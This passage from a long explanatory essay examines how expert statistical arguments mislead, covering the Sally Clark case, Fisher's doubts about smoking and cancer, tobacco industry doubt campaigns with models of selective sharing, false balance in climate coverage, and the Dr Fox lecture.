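Even if Meadow had been right about independence, 1 in 73 million would only be the chance that a family of this kind, picked in advance, would lose two babies to SIDS. Some newspapers reported it as the chance that Clark's sons had died naturally. By the same reasoning, every lottery winner almost certainly cheated, because an honest win is so unlikely. The Royal Statistical Society called this a serious error of logic, known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

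Two babies had died, so something very unlikely had already happened. The jury had to decide which unlikely explanation was more probable, and a mother murdering two babies is also extremely rare. Meadow's figure left out this comparison. He also based his estimate on features of Clark's family that made SIDS look rarer, although, as Sesardic notes, murders of babies are rarer in such families too.

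Bayes' rule, a formula for weighing explanations against evidence, gives a way to make the comparison. Sesardic writes it for this case as three ratios multiplied together:

P(2S | E) / P(2M | E) = P(S) / P(M) × P(S₂ | S) / P(M₂ | M) × P(E | 2S) / P(E | 2M)

P means "the probability of", and the vertical bar means "given". S is a SIDS death and M is a murder. S₂ and M₂ are a second SIDS death and a second murder in the same family, while 2S and 2M are two SIDS deaths and two murders. E is the medical and other evidence in the case. The first ratio compares how common single SIDS deaths and single murders are, the second compares how likely each is to happen again in the same family, and the third compares how well each explanation fits the evidence.

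The mathematician Ray Hill, in *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004), looked at how often such deaths recur. He was also active in the campaign to free Clark. By Sesardic's account, he put the chance of a baby being murdered at 1 in 21,700, and the chance of a second murder after a first at 0.78%. The Folbigg Inquiry, an Australian inquiry into another mother's convictions, reports his estimate that SIDS is five to ten times more likely for a second sibling. In the general population, SIDS killed about 1 baby in 1,300. These figures can go straight into the formula:

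- The first ratio is 21,700 / 1,300, or about 17, in favour of SIDS.
- The chance of a second SIDS death is five to ten times 1 in 1,300, which is 0.38% to 0.77%. Dividing by 0.78% gives a second ratio between about 0.5 and 1.
- Multiplying the two gives between 8 and 16.

So before anyone looks at the evidence about these children, two SIDS deaths are roughly 8 to 16 times as likely as two murders. If there are no other explanations, the probability that both deaths were SIDS is about 90%, not 1 in 73 million.

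Sesardic gets a very different answer. He assumes that 10% of deaths recorded as SIDS are undetected murders. Because so few baby murders are recorded, this cuts the first ratio from about 17 to 5.6. He also assumes that SIDS deaths are independent, and that a parent who has killed one baby undetected has a 10% chance of killing the next. On these assumptions, two murders are about 25 times as likely as two SIDS deaths. He took the last figure from Helen Joyce, a critic of the conviction, who considered it almost certainly too high. It can't be checked directly, because nobody has records of undetected murders. Because the answer depends so much on such guesses, no expert could honestly have given the jury a single number.

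The third ratio also matters. Joyce argued in the mathematics magazine Plus that Clark went to prison because the jury accepted that "lightning does not strike twice". Sesardic objects that the trial was mostly about medical evidence, and that the judge told the jury, "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". The prosecution pointed to a broken rib, a torn fold of skin in the mouth and bleeding around the spine, though the defence disputed what these meant. If the jury thought these findings were ten times as likely after murder as after SIDS, odds of 8 to 1 in favour of SIDS would become roughly even.

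The jury convicted Clark, and the judge sentenced her to life in prison. Her first appeal failed in 2000. The Royal Statistical Society complained in its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) that the appeal judges had relied on written submissions about the statistics without examining the experts. It had already urged courts to take statistical evidence only from qualified statisticians.

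Clark won her second appeal in 2003, mainly because of medical evidence the jury had never seen. According to *Simple Bayesian Problems*, a pathologist had withheld findings that her second son had a bacterial blood infection of a kind known to cause sudden infant death. So the choice between SIDS and murder had left out a third possibility. The General Medical Council struck Meadow off the medical register in 2005. A court reversed that decision the following year, and the council's appeal succeeded only in part. Clark died in 2007 of acute alcohol intoxication.

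## Why did Ronald Fisher's case against the link between smoking and cancer convince people?

Unlike Meadow, whose critics said he did not understand the statistics he was using, Sir Ronald Fisher was one of the founders of modern statistics. Between 1957 and 1960 he argued in letters, lectures and a pamphlet that nobody had shown that cigarettes cause lung cancer. They do, and the evidence was already much stronger than his audiences would have learned from him. But most of his facts were right, and one of his main ideas, that genes influence who smokes, has held up well.

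### What Fisher was arguing against

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, according to *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950). Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a medical statistician, eventually questioned about 1,500 hospital patients with lung cancer and a similar number with other conditions. Cigarette smokers, especially heavy smokers, were more common among the cancer patients.

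A study like this relies on sick people's memories, so researchers also began recording the habits of healthy people and tracking who died. In a large American study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, lung cancer killed 104 in every 100,000 smokers a year, compared with 10 in every 100,000 non-smokers. Doll and Hill followed about 40,000 British doctors in the same way.

In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, a lecture to a general audience, Fisher (1958) mentioned a report that nineteen investigations agreed, but he called them "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". That was unfair to the studies of healthy people, which did not depend on patients' memories. Hill later wrote that he gave a good deal of weight to similar results "reached in quite different ways" (quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*).

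Fisher's reputation was enormous, and his qualifications would have seemed to listeners an unusually good match for the topic. He had developed the theory of the randomised experiment, which is still the standard way to show that one thing causes another. He had also been a professor of genetics at Cambridge, and his alternative explanation for the cancer figures was genetic. The topic also involved epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, but few listeners would have noticed that this was not his field.

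Some educated people relied on Fisher. In 1957 a doctor named Piney criticised a Spectator columnist's scepticism in a letter to the magazine, *Cigarettes and Lung Cancer*. The columnist replied that the statistics had inconsistencies nobody could account for, and cited Fisher. Decades later a reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog recalled that his father, a physician and a smoker, knew just enough about statistics "to take comfort from Fisher". These anecdotes don't show how many people Fisher persuaded.

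### Three explanations for one correlation

In his lecture, Fisher borrowed an example from the statistician Udny Yule. In years when Britain imported a lot of apples, it also had a lot of divorces, and nobody thought either caused the other. When two things, A and B, go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both.

An experimenter can rule out the last two explanations by randomising. If a coin toss decides which field gets the fertiliser, neither the crop nor the soil can have influenced the choice. Fisher said that to do the same for smoking, researchers would have to forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and force another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Nobody could do that, so the other explanations remained possible.

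All of this is correct, but it is true of every observational study, so it can't show that the evidence about smoking was weak. Fisher knew this. He praised John Snow, who had combined many types of inquiry to trace cholera to contaminated water without a randomised experiment. Fisher therefore needed to show that the rival explanations were plausible in the case of smoking.

Fisher offered two other explanations for the link. One was that the early stages of cancer made people smoke. He suggested that a precancerous lung is slightly inflamed for years, and that people reach for a cigarette when something irritates them. He didn't press this idea, and it fits badly with the fact that most smokers start young, decades before lung cancer usually appears.

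Fisher preferred the explanation that a person's genes might cause both the smoking and the cancer. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, and people with blood group A get more stomach cancer. If smokers and non-smokers also differed genetically, he argued, we should expect their cancers to differ too.

### The twins

Identical twins share all their genes, while non-identical twins share about half on average. If genes affect smoking, identical twins should have more similar smoking habits. Fisher obtained records of male twins from a German geneticist and reported that 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) had distinctly different habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (about half).

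Critics replied that identical twins might simply copy each other more. Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*, a letter to Nature, answered with new data from a London psychiatrist, Eliot Slater, mostly on female twins:

| Pairs of twins | Alike in smoking | Unlike | Share alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, all | 44 | 9 | 83% |
| Identical, separated at or soon after birth | 23 | 4 | 85% |
| Identical, brought up together | 21 | 5 | 81% |
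| Non-identical | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The separated twins were as alike as those who grew up together, so copying could not explain much of the resemblance. This answered the objection well, though the sample was small and Fisher gave few details of how the data were collected.

The twin data support only half of the hypothesis, however. They showed that genes influence smoking, but not that the same genes cause lung cancer, because neither set of data recorded any cancers. For that, Fisher relied on the remark that genetically different groups "would be expected to differ in cancer incidence". They might well differ a little, in either direction. But to account for the figures without smoking causing cancer, smokers' genes would have to give them about ten times as much lung cancer as non-smokers' genes.

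### The puzzle of the inhalers

Fisher's most striking evidence came from Doll and Hill's own patients. If smoke causes lung cancer, smokers who inhale should get it more often. But about 62% of the male smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with about 68% of those without it.

In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, a pamphlet of his letters and lectures, Fisher (1959) compared inhalers with non-inhalers among men who smoked similar amounts. If inhalers had been as likely as non-inhalers to be in the cancer group, it would have included about 445 of them. It included about 399, or 10% fewer, a difference he judged statistically significant. He asked sarcastically why Doll and Hill had not announced that inhaling prevents cancer.

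They had not hidden the result, though Fisher also suggested that they had said as little about it as possible. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial published with their first paper in the British Medical Journal, reported this "unexpected result". Fisher had a better complaint about their later survey of doctors, which did not ask about inhaling, even though doctors were the people most likely to understand the question.

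The anomaly was real, and it took decades to explain. *Inhaling and lung cancer* (1983) reports a study of 2,108 male smokers that measured carbon monoxide in their blood instead of relying on what they said about inhaling. Heavy smokers took in more smoke from each cigarette than light smokers did, even among men who said they didn't inhale. Indirect evidence also suggested that when heavy smokers inhale deeply, some of the smoke may pass beyond the main airways, so that less tar settles there.

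So Fisher was right to ask for more research on inhaling. But he also said that even equal cancer rates in inhalers and non-inhalers would be "a fair knock-out" for the theory that smoke in the lungs causes cancer. That claim was much too strong, because people who don't deliberately inhale still breathe in some smoke.

Fisher's own table also showed a larger effect that he passed over. Among men who smoked fewer than five cigarettes a day, 24 had cancer and 38 did not, compared with 45 and 23 among those who smoked fifty or more. The odds of being in the cancer group were about three times as high for the heaviest smokers as for the lightest, while inhaling made a difference of about a tenth.

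Fisher replied that the higher cancer rates in heavy smokers, and the lower rates in people who had quit, merely restated the main association, and that any theory that explained one would explain the others. But his theory could explain them only if the genes that caused cancer also influenced how much people smoked and whether they managed to stop. He accused his opponents of "special pleading" when they made similar assumptions to explain why pipe smokers got less cancer.

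### Men, women and the missing thirty years

Fisher's other argument was that smoking had increased far more among women than among men over the previous fifty years, yet lung cancer was rising faster in men. He concluded that there was "no reasonable ground at all" for blaming the rise on tobacco.

This argument overlooks how slowly lung cancer develops. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, explains that cigarette smoking was rare among men until the First World War and among women until about thirty years later. The risk climbs steeply with the number of years since a person started. In the 1950s many men had smoked cigarettes for decades and most women had not, so the smoking theory predicts a faster rise in lung cancer among men.

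The trend was a much bigger problem for Fisher's own theory, because a population's genes cannot change much in 25 years. He admitted that genes didn't explain the rise in lung cancer, but said that the rise and the difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers might have separate causes. He suggested that better diagnosis and the growth of cities might explain the rise. *Causation, mediation and explanation* treats the rapid rise as an effective refutation of his hypothesis. He could still have been right if the two had separate causes, but then it would be a coincidence that lung cancer became common after cigarettes did.

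### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Fisher's critics could not rule out an unknown gene. In a short appendix to *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), however, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues worked out how strong the gene's link with smoking would have to be to explain the higher cancer rate among smokers.

Suppose that smoking has no effect at all, and that a hidden factor X multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by r. Let f₁ be the share of smokers who have X, and f₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. If people without X have a risk of b, people with X have a risk of rb. The average risk is then b[f₁r + (1 − f₁)] for smokers and b[f₀r + (1 − f₀)] for non-smokers. Dividing one by the other removes b:

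observed risk ratio = [f₁r + (1 − f₁)] / [f₀r + (1 − f₀)]

However large r is, this ratio can't exceed f₁/f₀. To see why, multiply the top by f₀ and the bottom by f₁:

- The top becomes f₀f₁r − f₀f₁ + f₀.
- The bottom becomes f₀f₁r − f₀f₁ + f₁.

The two lines differ only in the last term, and f₀ is smaller than f₁. So f₀ times the top is less than f₁ times the bottom, and the top divided by the bottom is therefore less than f₁/f₀.

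Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For some other factor, X, to explain that, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even then, X could explain the difference only if it were extremely dangerous. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had X, and X multiplied the risk by ten, smokers would have only 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers. If X multiplied the risk by a hundred, they would have 8.3 times the risk.

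*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) gives the ratio for heavy smokers as about 60. X would then have to be about 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every heavy smoker had X, no more than about one in 60 non-smokers could have X.

The inequality does not prove that no such factor exists. But Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or even suggested one, and Hill added in 1965 that anything so closely tied to smoking "should be easily detectable". Researchers did look for differences between smokers and non-smokers. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* describes a survey that asked people whether they ever felt like smashing things for no good reason. Answering "very often" was the sign of neuroticism most strongly linked with smoking, and that answer was only 2.6 times as common among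 smokers. By the inequality, the trait could not have produced a risk ratio above 2.6, however much it raised the risk of cancer.

Fisher's twin data did not help him answer the inequality, because they could not show how much more common any gene was among smokers. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reports that Fisher never replied to it. He was still giving his lecture in February 1960, about a year after the inequality was published.

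The inequality was sound, but other parts of the same paper were not. Joseph Berkson, another sceptical statistician, had pointed out that smokers also died more often of many other diseases, and he found it implausible that smoking could cause them all. Smoking was linked to more extra deaths from heart disease than from lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues argued that ratios of death rates, which made lung cancer stand out, were a better guide to causes than counts of extra deaths. Poole thinks their arguments for this were flawed and may have delayed recognition that smoking causes heart disease. He suspects that scientists would have noticed the flaws sooner if Cornfield and colleagues had been wrong about lung cancer.

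### Why did he argue this way?

*How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (Gelman, 2022) collects several explanations for Fisher's mistake, many of them from *When Genius Errs* (Stolley, 1991), a critical review of his work on smoking. Fisher was a smoker and disliked criticism of how he lived. He had just retired and enjoyed the attention. He had spent much of his career on genetics and thought medical researchers neglected it. Stolley also thinks Fisher worked best on one small set of data at a time, knew little about studies that compare people with and without a disease, and never tried to put all the evidence together.

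Fisher's writings best support the last of these explanations. He discussed one anomaly after another, first pipe smokers, then inhalers, then women, and hardly discussed the size of the main effect. The other explanations are reasonable guesses about his character.

Fisher was also a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. Forensic experts slanted their scores after one short meeting with the lawyer who was supposedly paying them, so the consulting work could have influenced Fisher without his noticing. But his hypothesis also fitted interests he had held for decades, and the historian Robert Proctor, a severe critic of the industry, suspects that Fisher was naive and did not mean to mislead people.

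Fisher himself gave a different reason, his hatred of propaganda. He wrote his first letter after the British Medical Journal called for "all the modern devices of publicity" to warn people about cigarettes. This reminded him of wartime, and he objected to frightening perhaps a hundred million smokers "without knowing for certain" that they had anything to fear. He still thought it perfectly rational for a person to give up smoking as insurance against an uncertain danger.

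Whether to warn people before the proof is complete depends on which mistake would be worse. A false alarm would have worried smokers and deprived them of a pleasure, but they could die for lack of a warning. Fisher's skill in statistics gave him no special authority to judge this, yet his audiences took his judgment as part of his scientific case.

One of Gelman's readers defends Fisher by pointing out that he mostly asked for more research, and that scepticism about a surprising new finding is healthy. Fisher did hedge about his own theory, telling his lecture audience, "I do not put forth any explanation as proved," but he was far less careful about his opponents. He wrote that no statistician he knew thought the matter settled, called cigarettes "possibly an entirely imaginary cause" of the rise in cancer, and predicted that the case against them would turn out to be "a catastrophic and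 complacent howler". A smoker could easily have concluded that the danger was probably imaginary, when Fisher's arguments supported only the claim that it was not yet proved.

### What genetics later found

Later research has confirmed that genes influence smoking. *Genetic Influences on Smoking Behavior and Nicotine Dependence* reports that in twin studies, genes account for about half of the variation in cigarette smoking on average, with estimates ranging from 28% to 84%.

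Geneticists have found variants linked to both smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher had speculated. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *New research explores role of genetics in smoking and lung cancer*, one copy of the variants raises the risk of lung cancer by about 30% and two copies by about 70%. More than half of people have at least one copy. Carriers who smoke take in more nicotine and toxins from each cigarette, so the variants make smoking more harmful to them.

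These variants are far too weak to explain the link between smoking and cancer in the way Fisher proposed. A hidden factor that multiplies risk by r can't produce a risk ratio greater than r. Even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did, smokers would have only r times the risk. A variant that multiplies the risk by 1.7 therefore can't explain a ninefold difference.

Identical twins also allow a more direct test of the theory. If genes explained the whole link, in pairs where only one twin smoked, both twins should be equally likely to get lung cancer. *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking* (2016), a study of twins in the Nordic countries, found that the twin who had smoked developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the twin who never had. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 14, but even the low end is well above the ratio of 1 that Fisher's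 theory predicts.

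## How do sponsors and journalists distort the picture without falsifying research?

While Fisher was pointing out anomalies in the evidence about smoking, American cigarette companies were running a campaign to publicise doubts like his. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) takes its history of the campaign from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

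In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours, and national newspapers reported it widely. The heads of six tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to use science to counter the scientific evidence against smoking. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that supporting science would be better than shunning it.

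In 1954 tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. Its official role was to support research on tobacco and health, but it mainly looked for, funded and promoted research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The companies' own scientists had already linked smoking to various health risks. That year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. The committee survived under a new name until a 1998 legal settlement required it to close, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

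Weatherall and colleagues distinguish two parts of this campaign, neither of which requires anyone to invent or alter a result. Selective sharing means publicising only the genuine results that favour one side, as the pamphlet did. Biased production means paying for many studies and publishing only the favourable ones.

It is hard to tell from the history how much difference the campaign made. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave money to politicians, so attitudes might have changed slowly anyway. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model to find out what selective sharing could do on its own.

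### A propagandist who never lies

The model involves a choice between two actions, which could be two medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, and works with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small number. But the people in the model know only that B's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each simulation repeats the same steps:

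1. Each scientist starts with a random credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely they think it is that B is better.
2. Scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The others use A, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Scientists look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their credences by Bayes' rule.
4. Policy makers, who do no research and start out doubting B, update in the same way on results from the scientists they listen to.
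5. A propagandist who wants people to prefer A searches all the scientists' results and sends the policy makers only those that make B look worse.

In many simulations, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse, even though everyone in the model reported real results and no scientist was biased.

Suppose that B really works 55% of the time, and that the rival hypothesis is 45%. About 26% of studies with ten patients will show fewer than five successes, just by chance. Bayes' rule takes a simple form here, because each study multiplies the odds that B is better by

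(0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

Four successes and six failures give an exponent of −2, which multiplies the odds by about 0.67. A policy maker with a credence of 0.5 would lower it to 0.40. That is a sensible response to one weak study, but ten such results would lower the credence from 0.5 to below 0.02.

Scientists need to run only about forty studies to produce ten unfavourable ones. Together, the forty would contain about 220 successes and 180 failures. Someone who started at even odds and saw all forty studies would end up about 3,000 to 1 in favour of B.

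Policy makers in the model also hear from some scientists directly, so Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. A hundred ten-patient studies will have about 100 more successes than failures in total, but the 26 or so unfavourable ones, which the propagandist shares, will have about 79 more failures than successes. Under the formula, a policy maker who listens to half of the scientists is pulled about +50 by them and −79 by the propagandist, and so drifts towards the false belief. With these numbers, a policy maker would have to listen to about four-fifths of the scientists to break even.

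### Why small studies help the propagandist

Larger studies give the propagandist far fewer misleading results to promote. The table shows the effect of study size when the total is 1,000 patients and B works 55% of the time.

| Patients per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study makes B look worse | Unfavourable studies expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
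| 100 | 10 | 13% | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | almost none |

A bigger difference between the treatments has the same effect. If B worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-patient studies would make it look worse. Weatherall and colleagues expect propagandists to do well in medicine, because human bodies vary so much that studies often conflict.

More scientists can make things worse. If each policy maker has time to listen to only ten of them, every additional scientist gives the propagandist more results to choose from, and the policy maker never hears about those results directly. Earlier work with similar models found that scientists who take longer to agree are less likely to settle on a wrong answer, but long disputes can also harm the public by giving a propagandist who is winning more time to change people's minds.

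Weatherall and colleagues also modelled biased production, in which the propagandist pays for new studies of B and hides those that favour it. Suppose the propagandist can pay for 1,000 patients. One study of all 1,000 would almost certainly support B, leaving nothing to publish. A thousand studies of one patient each would produce about 450 failures, and by publishing only those, the propagandist could make it look as if B had never worked. No journal would print one-patient studies, so the propagandist does best with the smallest studies that people will accept.

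In this version, more scientists always help, because their results reach the policy makers and don't help the propagandist. But selective sharing often suits an industry better, because it costs little and nobody can dismiss independent scientists' studies as industry research. Universities make it easier by rewarding scientists for publishing many papers, which encourages small studies. Weatherall and colleagues recommend spending the same money on a few large ones.

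### What the model leaves out

A policy maker in the model can count the same study twice, once when a scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. This decides the outcome in the example above. If the policy maker who listens to half of the scientists counted each study only once, the propagandist could add only about −40 to the scientists' +50, and the policy maker would slowly move towards the truth. When Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without double counting, the patterns were similar but the propagandist was less effective, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists. They argue that double counting is realistic because people find evidence more convincing when they hear it repeatedly.

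It seems a more serious limitation that the policy makers also never suspect the propagandist. Suppose one knew that scientists had done a hundred ten-patient studies and that the propagandist had sent every unfavourable one. If B worked only 45% of the time, about 50 of the studies should have been unfavourable, so receiving only 26 would be good evidence that B is better. But someone who receives a pamphlet full of studies rarely knows how many others exist. General distrust is not a safe remedy, because two of the researchers who built the model had found earlier that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

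Weatherall and colleagues rely on the historians' documents for what happened in the 1950s, since a simulation can't establish that. They conclude that the campaign was probably an important cause of the long delay in regulating tobacco. Their model supports a narrower claim, that selective sharing can mislead people who reason well about everything they hear. It doesn't estimate how many years of delay the companies gained.

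### Funding the right scientists

A sponsor can influence a field by choosing whom to fund, without hiding any results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat. Arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, so many doctors assumed that suppressing them would save lives.

Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs might sometimes make arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients died, which takes years to measure. Drug companies funded two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which takes days or weeks. The companies also organised a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth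 to chair it.

When Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side-effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept using the quick measure published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Even scientists without industry money began using it. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

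The forensic experts in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment shifted their scores towards whichever side had hired them. Morganroth, by contrast, already held his views before the companies paid him, and several industry-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. If someone had asked whether money had changed the minds of Morganroth or these researchers, the truthful answer could have been no.

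Holman and Bruner tested the explanation with a model of 20 scientists choosing between a drug and no treatment. The drug is the worse choice, with a success rate of 45% compared with 50% for no treatment. The scientists use different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. A company gives extra money to scientists who use those methods, so they can run more trials. When scientists leave, their replacements tend to learn methods from the most productive people in the field.

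Even modest company funding made the scientific community less likely to settle on the right answer, although the money didn't change any scientist's beliefs or choices. It could have this effect only if scientists already used different methods. Public funding made things worse when it went to the most productive scientists, because company money had helped some of them become productive. It helped when the public funder ignored industry-funded work when choosing whom to support.

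Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows from the start how each scientist's method will turn out, which no real company could. They built a version in which the company learns from experience, and the company still misled the scientists. They also doubt that a public funder could reliably identify industry-funded work, since researchers often fail to disclose it. In their simulations, a funder that chose scientists at random counteracted the company's influence.

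Reviews that pool many clinical studies have found that industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, even though their methods are at least as good. Industrial selection, in which companies fund researchers whose methods already tend to produce favourable results, could explain part of this. Sponsors could also be choosing weak comparison drugs or suppressing unwelcome results.

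### Research that changes the subject

Sponsors can also pay for good research on a different danger. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was important, and it also helped the companies suggest that something other than cigarettes was to blame for the disease.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction" and argues that technology companies benefit from it too. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing misinformation. Such research may be useful, but it directs attention to what users do rather than how companies design their platforms.

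In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Of these articles, 49% had such ties, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20%. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered.

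Most of the 1,210 authors had no ties. The top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more articles in the sample had a tie. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor. Articles with ties received roughly twice as much attention on average from other scientists, policy makers and the news, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is company publicity, better data or the researchers themselves.

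Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms work. Industrial distraction would produce this pattern, but it could also arise without any such plan, for example if researchers who study users' behaviour need more help from the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that funding changed what scientists studied. They also count a joint paper with a company employee as a tie, which is a much weaker connection than a salary. Their figures show how little readers can find out about who worked with whom, but not that the articles are wrong.

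### Journalists who give both sides

A journalist can distort the evidence while trying to be fair. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime.

Weatherall and colleagues tested this by replacing the propagandist in their model with a journalist, who became the policy makers' only source. In each round the journalist reported one result in favour of B and one against it. If one side had no new result, the journalist repeated an old one. The researchers compared this journalist with one who picked two results at random and one who reported everything.

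Balanced reporting never made the policy makers' beliefs more accurate than they would otherwise have been, and often made them much less accurate. The beliefs still moved towards the truth, but slowly. With ten-patient studies and a true success rate of 55%, the average favourable study has about 6.8 successes and the average unfavourable one about 3.5. The two nearly cancel out, so a balanced pair moves the odds only about a quarter as far as two studies picked at random.

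Journalists call it false balance when equal coverage makes a lopsided debate look even. Teachers and writers of review articles also have to choose which studies to mention, and Weatherall and colleagues warn that they can unintentionally mislead people in the same way.

### Who appears in the news about climate change?

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, tried to measure the imbalance in coverage of climate change. They listed 386 "contrarians", people who publicly oppose the scientific consensus, and compared them with the 386 most-cited climate scientists. They then counted how often each group appeared in about 100,000 articles published between 2000 and 2016. The answer depends heavily on which outlets and people are included:

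| Comparison | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All sources, including blogs | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 30 mainstream outlets, published researchers only | 1,619 | 2,235 |

Contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than climate scientists overall, but the two groups were almost equal in mainstream outlets. Only 224 of the contrarians had published climate research. When Petersen and colleagues compared these 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists, the scientists appeared in 38% more mainstream articles. The paper's abstract gives the first two comparisons but omits the third, although the text calls it the "most relevant" case.

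Even so, the scientists' lead in coverage was small compared with their lead in research, where other papers had cited them more than seven times as often. Petersen and colleagues suggest that journalists were looking for balance. But only about 7% of the 2,256 articles they read from six major outlets featured people from both lists, and 12% did at the Wall Street Journal. These are minimum figures, because an article might have quoted someone who was on neither list. They still suggest that the two sides seldom appeared together as they do in the model.

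The climate scientist Judith Curry, who was on the list of contrarians, called the paper the worst she had ever seen in a reputable journal. In *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’*, Curry (2019) objects that the paper compares politicians and journalists on one side with scientists on the other. Al Gore and Greta Thunberg, who get far more coverage than most contrarians, aren't counted on either side. She also complains that the researchers relied on DeSmog, a campaigning website, to identify contrarians. One man on the list, Scott Denning, supports the consensus and had defended it at a contrarian conference.

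In *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist*, a letter for the National Association of Scholars, Wood describes the paper by Petersen and colleagues as a call for censorship. Petersen and colleagues urged journalists to pay less attention to contrarians and more to career experts, which is advice about whom to interview rather than a ban. They removed individuals' names from the figures about two weeks after publication.

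Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) concede in *Addendum* that eight people qualified for both lists, some because the software had confused them with scientists who shared their surname. The researchers kept all eight as contrarians and say this doesn't affect their main findings. Even eight people might make a difference, though, because coverage was very uneven. The average contrarian appeared in 104 articles, but half appeared in fewer than 23. The researchers also counted every mention of a name, so an article that debunked a contrarian added to that person's total.

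Petersen and colleagues also selected the two groups differently, choosing many of the contrarians from people who already spoke in public and the scientists by their citations. They admit that it would therefore be circular to conclude that contrarians are more visible, and say that their real finding is the mismatch between coverage and research. That mismatch is large enough that most of the criticisms don't overturn it. But much of the contrarians' extra coverage came from blogs and smaller sites, so the study is weak evidence that mainstream journalists gave them equal time.

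## What makes an expert's argument sound convincing?

Sponsors and journalists influence which experts the public hears. Whether listeners believe an expert depends partly on the argument, but also on the speaker's title, delivery and confidence, the use of technical-looking details, and how clear the argument feels. Psychologists have tested most of these factors by changing one while keeping the argument the same. Some of the most famous results are weaker than their reputation suggests.

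### A title and a lively delivery

In the early 1970s Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as Dr Fox, with an impressive but invented biography. Armstrong (1980) describes the talk as a mixture of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The audience of psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators then had half an hour to discuss it with him. They rated the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense.

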